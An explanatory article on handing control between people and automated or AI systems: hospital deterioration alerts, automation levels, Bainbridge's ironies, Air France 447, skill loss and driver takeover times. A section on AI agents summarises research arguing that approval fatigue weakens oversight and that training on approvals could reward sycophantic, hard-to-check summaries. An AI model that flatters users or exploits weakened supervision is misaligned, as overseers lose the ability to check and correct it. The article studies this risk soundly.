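# Designing handoffs between human and automated control in AI-assisted decision systems

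## What is a handoff between a person and an automated system?

A handoff is a point at which control of a decision or task passes between a person and an automated system, in either direction. One occurs when a driver switches on motorway automation, and another when the car signals the driver to steer again. Engineers and psychologists have studied handoffs since at least the 1970s, and the subject has widened as AI has moved into hospitals, cars and software development. Handoffs matter because even when the person and the machine each do their own part well, someone can be harmed if control passes too late or to a person who cannot use it.

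### Five kinds of handoff in one hospital system

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses software to score its inpatients for risk of sudden collapse. The score, called the Epic Deterioration Index, comes from a machine-learning tool in Epic Systems' electronic health record. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates the score on a scale of 0 to 100 from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a score of 60 or more sets off a red alert, a text message that gives the rapid response team the main reason for the alert. This team goes to any ward where a patient is failing. The hospitals send the alerts to that team rather than to the bedside nurse or the attending physician to avoid delay and extra paperwork.

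Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward, an 18% drop in the odds of death after adjusting for how sick the patients were. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in care over the same period, and the researchers credit staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts.

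Control passes between people and software several times in a system like this. The hospital first delegates the job of watching every chart to the software, since no nurse could reread them all every 15 minutes. The red alert is a recommendation, an AI output that proposes an answer but leaves the decision to a person. Here it proposes that the patient needs a critical-care visit, and the team decides what to do.

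An approval step is a handoff in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. RWJBarnabas has no such step between the score and the text message, but Kaiser Permanente's similar program in Northern California does. A nurse at a remote desk reads the patient's chart after each alert and decides whether to contact the response nurse in the hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality.

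Two changes to the example illustrate the other kinds of handoff. If the index gave no score when a patient's laboratory results were missing, and prompted a nurse to examine the patient instead, that would be a deferral, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. If the record system crashed, the ward nurses would have to monitor patients themselves, using a score they can work out by hand. That would be a takeover, in which a person must resume a running task from automation. The nurses might have some minutes to organise themselves, but in most takeovers, especially in cars, the person has seconds.

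### What has to pass

A handoff works only if the receiving person or machine gets four things: authority to act, knowledge of the situation, time to act and responsibility for the result. This list is close to one in the literature on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes such control as a combination of understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility, and cites an earlier definition that adds an adequate timeframe. It also acknowledges that the phrase has no agreed definition and that people who endorse it disagree about how to put it into practice. The four items are more useful as a checklist than as a definition, because a handoff can transfer any three of them without the fourth.

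The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the standard case of authority without knowledge. The aircraft's automated system, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The pilots were in command and could switch it off. But as Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the manual did not mention the system and nobody had trained the pilots to override it.

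Responsibility without authority is more ordinary. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, who has asked not to work a certain shift. The nurse spends the week looking for someone on the staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and turns up for work. Later in the shift, the nurse checks AI-generated orders for errors and can suggest corrections. The staff are still responsible for the patients, although none of them can change who is on the ward. Liu and Xu's test for this is that if a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must provide a way to change it, and the change must take effect.

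A system can also give people information without making anyone responsible for acting on it. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that when a hospital warning score changes on a desktop screen, busy nurses and physicians usually miss it until the patient has already deteriorated. Any of them could have seen the score, but nobody was assigned to respond to it. Kaiser addresses this by requiring the response nurse to assess the patient and record the assessment within three hours of the alert.

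Time is the hardest of the four to provide, because the situation determines how much there is. A car that returns control one second before a collision gives the driver authority and responsibility but not enough time to act. When a person could never respond in time, as with airbags and pacemakers, Shneiderman recommends letting the system act on its own and putting the human effort into design, testing and monitoring.

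### The handoff as a control surface

A handoff is the point where the model and the staff meet. A small change there in threshold, timing or display will change what the whole system does, even if the model and the staff stay the same. In this way a handoff is like a control surface on an aircraft, such as the rudder, which is small but can turn the whole aircraft by moving a few degrees.

Thresholds show this most clearly, because there are numbers. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran six warning scores over the records of 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven campuses. One of the six was the Epic index that RWJBarnabas uses. They looked at two alert thresholds for it, 41 and 54:

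| | Alert at 41 | Alert at 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| Deteriorations caught | 82.0% | 53.7% |
| Median warning | 31 hours | 1 hour |

Deterioration here means a transfer from the ward to intensive care or a death on the ward. The lower threshold catches 4,718 more deteriorations but also triggers alerts on 83,475 more stays, or roughly 18 more stays for each extra deterioration caught. The model is the same in both columns. Warning time falls at the higher threshold partly because the researchers entered zero hours for every case that never reached the threshold, and nearly half of the cases never reached 54. RWJBarnabas set its red alert higher still, at 60, after its first trials proved oversensitive.

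The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built a system that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when that risk passes a threshold. The system then silences all pages about that patient for six hours to spare staff repeated alarms. As a result, a patient who gets much worse an hour after the first page will not trigger another for five more hours.

Kaiser has tried two ways of displaying the scores. In its two pilot hospitals, ward clinicians could see them on dashboards updated every six hours. When the program spread to 19 more hospitals, Kaiser hid the scores from hospital staff to limit alert fatigue and had the remote nurses monitor them hourly. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold in those 19 hospitals with similar patients at times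 and places where the program was not yet running. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the program. This result supports the program as a whole, but the study did not compare the two displays, so it cannot show that hiding the scores was the better choice.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) provides more direct evidence that what happens at the threshold matters. It studied the use of the Epic index in four general medicine units of one hospital, where an alert started a joint routine among nurses and physicians. Patients just above and just below an alert threshold are about equally sick, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold suggests an effect of the alert and the staff's response to it. Among 963 patients, those at the threshold who got the alert were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have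 a response-team call, an intensive-care transfer or a cardiac arrest. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points.

At RWJBarnabas, which used the same index, response-team calls rose from 25.3% of high-risk stays to 37.5%. The two results do not contradict each other, because the patients and the measures differ. But one hospital sent its alerts to the ward's own nurses and physicians and the other sent them to the response team, which probably contributed to the difference. The index is not especially accurate. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.808 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, which staff can calculate without a computer. If the fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas is real, the handoff probably caused much of it.

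### Levels and stages of automation

A widely used way to describe how people and machines divide a task is a ladder. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
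4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

Recommendations are at levels 2 to 4, and approval steps are at level 5. Level 6 can look like an approval step on the screen, but the system acts unless the person objects.

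In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the task. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. In the hospital example, software does nearly all the gathering and analysis, while people choose the treatment and give it, so a single level can't describe the whole system.

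The engineering body SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation with six levels, from 0 to 5. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for handoffs, because at Level 3 the design relies on a driver who has been allowed to stop paying attention. At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them.

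Experts disagree about whether such ladders help designers. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He would use two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. His example is a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning. Even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

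The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, sets out how the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply to critics of levels of automation. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters measure how each division of work affects people's awareness and workload. A system can also move between levels as conditions change. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, using eight named levels. Experts who tried the designs preferred a different level for each stage of a decision, with human approval for dangerous actions and automatic execution for routine manoeuvres. Only four experts took part, so the study illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

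The hospital systems suggest a limit to how useful levels of automation are. RWJBarnabas and Kaiser would be at about the same level, since in both the software warns and a clinician decides. Yet they differ in who gets the alert first, what the ward can see, and whether a nurse screens the alert. A level records who chooses and who acts, and the difference between SAE Levels 2 and 3 shows how much that can matter. But it leaves out most of what the receiving person will know and how long that person will have to respond.

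### Other terms

Research on handoffs also uses terms for what happens to the person who receives control and for how well the person and the system perform together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | The interval from the request to take over until the person's first deliberate control input | The car sounds a chime, and four seconds later the driver turns the wheel |
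| Time budget | The time between the request and the moment the automation stops controlling the task | The same car stops steering ten seconds after the chime |
| Fallback state | The safe condition a system enters if nobody takes over | The driver has fainted, so the car slows to a halt with its hazard lights on |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next | A nurse sees falling blood pressure, suspects bleeding and expects shock |
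| Out of the loop | The state of someone who has stopped following a task because automation was doing it | A driver looks up from a film with no idea which cars are nearby |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search for evidence | A doctor sees a low risk score and skips the usual examination |
| Overreliance | Following the AI when it is wrong | A radiologist changes a correct reading to match the software's error |
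| Underreliance | Ignoring the AI when it is right | A ward dismisses a true alert after a week of false ones |
| Augmentation | The pair beats the person alone | A doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI 90%, and the two together 85% |
| Synergy | The pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone | The same doctor and AI together reach 93% |
| Cognitive forcing | A design that makes people think first | The software hides its diagnosis until the doctor has recorded one |
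| Calibrated | Said of confidence scores that match how often the system is right | Of the diagnoses a system offers with 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct |
| AI agent | An AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions of its own | A coding assistant edits files, runs the tests and fixes what fails |

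## Why do people struggle when automation hands a problem back?

People who take over from an automated system usually have to do the task when it is hardest, after a long time without doing it. The classic explanation is in psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms with some examples from aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate everything that can be specified exactly and leave the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The leftover tasks are watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. The designer did not choose these tasks because people are good at them, and often planned no support for them.

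Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make very few adjustments and the process settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine do this may now perform like an inexperienced one. That person will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Since a takeover usually means something is already wrong, Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

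Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned those skills.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, including what it has been doing and what it is about to do. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has to do so without it.

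Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings every hour doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

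Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they hardly ever fail and so their operators get none of the practice that frequent failures would provide.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its claims about vigilance and manual control draw on earlier studies, and much of the rest is reasoning about what the job requires.

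### Out of the loop

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested one part of this problem, the loss of situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is currently happening. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. The researchers varied the program's share of the decision-making from none to all. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide alone. Situation awareness was lower under automation, and where it was low, decisions after the failure were slower. Participants still perceived the facts about as well as before, but they understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

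Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. A better display would not fix this, because someone can look at every number on a screen without doing the thinking needed to understand the situation.

The National Academies review also lists poor feedback from the automation as a separate cause of out-of-the-loop problems, along with lapses in monitoring and misplaced trust. It adds that organisations automate tasks partly so that people can do other work, which draws their attention away from the automated task. A nurse whose software monitors the charts will be with another patient when the alert comes. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but the review finds that the improvement is generally too small to solve the problem.

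### Wrong modes and hidden faults

A person can pay attention and still misread what the automation is doing. Mode confusion occurs when someone believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, so a familiar input has an unfamiliar effect. SA Technologies, a research company that Endsley founded, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. One knob controlled both, depending on the mode. At a normal approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is a little under 1,000 feet per minute, so the mistake would have more than tripled the rate.

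Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, because it corrects the drift in readings that would otherwise have alerted the operator. The operator learns of the problem only when the correction reaches its limit, and by then there may be no margin left for recovery.

China Airlines Flight 006 shows how this happens. In 1985, one engine of the Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot stayed on and held the wings nearly level by steering against the uneven thrust. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the controls further and further to one side, and so would have known how much correction the aircraft needed. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications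 of the ACM on what AI designers can learn from aviation, cites the flight as an example of a crew relying on the autopilot during an emergency.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and raise an alarm when they are working unusually hard. A gradual decline is harder for an operator to notice than a sudden stop, although engineers often admire systems that degrade gracefully.

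### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed two years later.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed measurements no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust.

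The copilots now had to fly by hand and work out how fast they were going, since the speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers had also switched from "normal law", in which they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", in which they do not. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

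| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying copilot selects full thrust and raises the nose. |
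| About 02:11:06 | The three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 02:12:17 | The flying copilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

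The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speeds agreed within about a minute. By then the climb had used up the aircraft's speed. The copilot who was not flying had noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, and the nose came down for a few seconds. He was also reading out warning messages in no clear order and calling for the captain.

The stall warning made things worse in a way that fits Bainbridge's point about feedback. It stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall, because the speed readings were too low for the computers to treat as valid. When the copilot at the controls correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Someone without a clear picture could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

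Neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but he returned to the cockpit after the stall had begun. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours, but in the previous 30 days he had flown 39 hours and made two landings. On long-haul flights, the autopilot does nearly all of the flying between takeoff and landing.

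The BEA attributes the accident only partly to lack of practice. It also lists the frozen probes, the nose-up inputs, and the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault or to recognise the stall. Its 41 recommendations cover cockpit design and aircraft certification as well as training. One accident cannot show whether more automation generally makes failures harder to handle.

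### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues studied that question in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more stages of the task or had more authority within a stage. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely performance followed the degree of automation. On their scale, +1 means that scores always rose with more automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

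More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). More automation also correlated with lower situation awareness (−0.29 across 11). The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

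The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments covered this change, but only two measured performance after a failure, for which the figure was −0.90. The same research group ran both. This would be a useful rule for designers if the evidence were stronger, but most of the 18 experiments also used students on simplified tasks, and only three used experts.

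Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, using a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, they handled failures no worse, and their workload did not change as the effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces.

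*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, argues mainly that the automation in the nuclear study never failed. A valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept helping the crew, so it is not surprising that more help did no harm. The reply also objects to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered rather than their current values. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference.

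The first objection is a good one and limits what the nuclear result can show. A study of railway signalling has a similar limit. Balfe found in *Impact of Automation* that workload fell as automation increased, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, even during disruption. But disruption on the railway is different from a failure of the route-setting software.

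Together these studies suggest that the effect of more automation depends heavily on what fails. If the plant or the railway fails and the automation keeps working, more automation may well help. The lumberjack effect concerns cases like Air France 447, in which the automation itself stops. In laboratory studies of such cases, more automation fairly consistently leads to worse human performance, but nobody has yet measured this effect well among experts. Wickens and colleagues call its size in real workplaces an open question.

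### Do experts lose their skill?

The experiments above measure what happens minutes or hours after people stop doing a task. Bainbridge worried about skills fading over months and years, and there was little evidence about this from medicine until *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. Researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after.

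The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors also became much busier, doing 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming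 AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The medical importance of the drop is also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have changed how they look at the bowel rather than lost any skill. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, as if they were waiting for the marker to appear. A habit like that could form within three months, which seems a short time for decades of experience to fade. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation"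 and suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. This shift is harmless as long as the AI is available and correct, but the hospital has to plan for the times when it is not.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also raised the possibility that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the unaided group may have already used AI enough to get worse at working without it.

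More than a year later, the evidence was still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, rated the loss of unaided skill as a "signal", the label for findings from a single study or from designs that leave room for other explanations. It concluded that nobody yet knows how large such effects are or how long they last.

### AI agents and the people who oversee them

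In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can take so many different actions that its developer cannot test them all in advance, so somebody has to supervise it while it works. That person needs to know the task well, follow a long plan and read a lot of text quickly. But the agent has taken over the work through which people learn to do this, such as looking for evidence and comparing alternatives. As their judgement weakens and approval fatigue sets in, supervisors approve more with less checking.

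Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems, a practice with no equivalent in Bainbridge's plants. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to check properly. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, citing research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Users prefer this agreement even when it misleads them.

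Beginners may be worse off than experts. A control-room operator in 1983 had usually run the plant by hand at some point, but someone who learns programming with an AI agent may never develop the skill needed to check its work.

The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the argument for it. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people supervise agents badly, but not that they used to do it better. Other evidence includes developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early brain recordings showing reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither the accounts nor the recordings measure whether someone can catch an agent's mistake.

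Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because users must authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine returns pages for them to judge. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these will not solve the problem because people still need time and expertise to use them, and an explanation can be wrong.

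People who approve an agent's work need to keep their skills as long as the agent makes mistakes a person can catch, and a company that requires human approval is assuming that it does. Losing a skill does not always matter, however. Few programmers today can write machine code, and software has not suffered for it, because compilers do that job reliably. Agents could become that reliable at much of what they do.

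### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators at one automated plant already did this at night, without permission, unless managers were there to stop them. Where manual control is too risky or expensive, operators can practise on a simulator. Airline instructors, for example, introduce faults during simulator sessions. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has anticipated, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

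The National Academies review cites experiments in which mixing periods of manual control into automated work kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling sessions without AI and keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A hospital could then see whether its doctors are getting worse before the AI fails.

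When clinicians practise without AI on real patients, those patients may miss its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Simulated examinations avoid this problem if they are realistic enough to maintain the skill.

Even with practice, an operator needs minutes to understand what is happening, so Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. If there is less time, well-practised emergency responses may provide more. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build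 the plant.

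## How much time and warning does a driver need to take over?

A driver has only seconds to work out what has gone wrong, while an operator in one of Bainbridge's control rooms might have several minutes. In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to start steering or braking after a request to take over. They then need several more seconds to finish the manoeuvre, and some take far longer than average to start it. The research suggests a time budget of about nine seconds for a typical driver, and more for slow drivers or difficult traffic. But some failures come without a request, so a time budget does not help with them.

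Most of this research concerns SAE Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away.

### From the request to stable control

A takeover begins when the automation reaches a system limit, a situation it was not designed to handle, such as a crash blocking the lane. If the system detects the limit, it requests a takeover, usually with a sound and a message on a screen. The driver has to notice the request, stop what they were doing and look at the road. Next they have to work out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and whether there is room to change lanes. They need to know this before they can begin to steer or brake sensibly. They then have to complete the manoeuvre and settle the car in its lane.

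Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Some researchers use an earlier endpoint, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) rejects this earlier endpoint because the time people take to reach for the wheel hardly varies between situations. Reaching for the wheel seems to be largely a reflex, so its timing reveals little about whether the driver understands what is happening.

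Even a deliberate input can come too early. A driver who swerves after one second may not have checked the next lane. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fast responses coincided with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and smaller safety margins. Hard braking also gives the driver behind less time to react.

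The speed and quality of a takeover seem to depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements. Quality depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A driver could therefore notice the request and start to steer quickly, but still change lanes badly because the traffic was too much for them.

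The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed. Many researchers use the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. But a driver can score well on this by braking violently. Liang, Calvert and van Lint counted 38 measures of takeover quality and found no agreed standard, which makes it difficult to compare experiments.

### How long drivers take

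Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. The broadest figures they cite come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 cases from earlier studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers recorded, the average was only 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not apply directly to real cars.

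The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers were no slower in that experiment, but when Li and colleagues had people read during automated driving, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. The form of the warning also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that drivers talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request alone and 2.11 seconds when a sound accompanied it.

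Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. An average of study averages is therefore a poor guide to how long slow drivers take, and a designer who plans for the average driver will leave them without enough time.

As an example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The curve and its spread are assumptions, although 1.5 seconds is within the range found in the experiments above.

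| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered before the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.7 seconds | 82 metres |
| 95th percentile | 5.6 seconds | 167 metres |
| 99th percentile | 7.9 seconds | 237 metres |

One driver in 20 would travel more than 167 metres, about twice the average distance, before doing anything deliberate. With a time budget of seven seconds, roughly 2% of drivers would not have acted by the time the automation stopped. Far more, about a third, would have too little time to change lanes safely if that takes four seconds after the first input. With a budget of ten seconds, that share falls to about 4%.

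### How long should the time budget be?

Experiments most often give drivers seven seconds to take over. Gold and colleagues tested this in 2013 and recommended at least seven seconds, though they noted that drivers given that long still showed low situation awareness. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its Level 3 cars ten seconds.

The review lists 11 experiments in which researchers recommended a time budget, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those eight experiments can show that a short budget is too short, but not where extra time stops helping.

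Takeover time also depends on the budget itself, because people often use the time they have. Shahini and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each tested several budgets, as Gold and colleagues had done:

| Experiment | Budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover time for each (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
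| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

The pattern is not universal. Clark and Feng found slightly faster responses with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5. But where it holds, a manufacturer cannot assume that takeover time measured under one budget will stay the same under another, because a short average may only mean that the drivers were rushed.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that outcomes follow an inverted U. As the time budget grows, takeovers first become safer and more comfortable, then stop improving, and then slowly get worse. Nobody has yet fitted this hypothesized curve to data. There is good evidence that very short budgets lead to overreactions and crashes. The case against long budgets is weaker, and is mostly that they are inefficient and that a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Yin and Pan found that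 older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

Speed matters as well, because a faster car covers more road in the same time. Tanshi and Söffker judged seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

#### Adding a buffer

The review's answer is to adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer**

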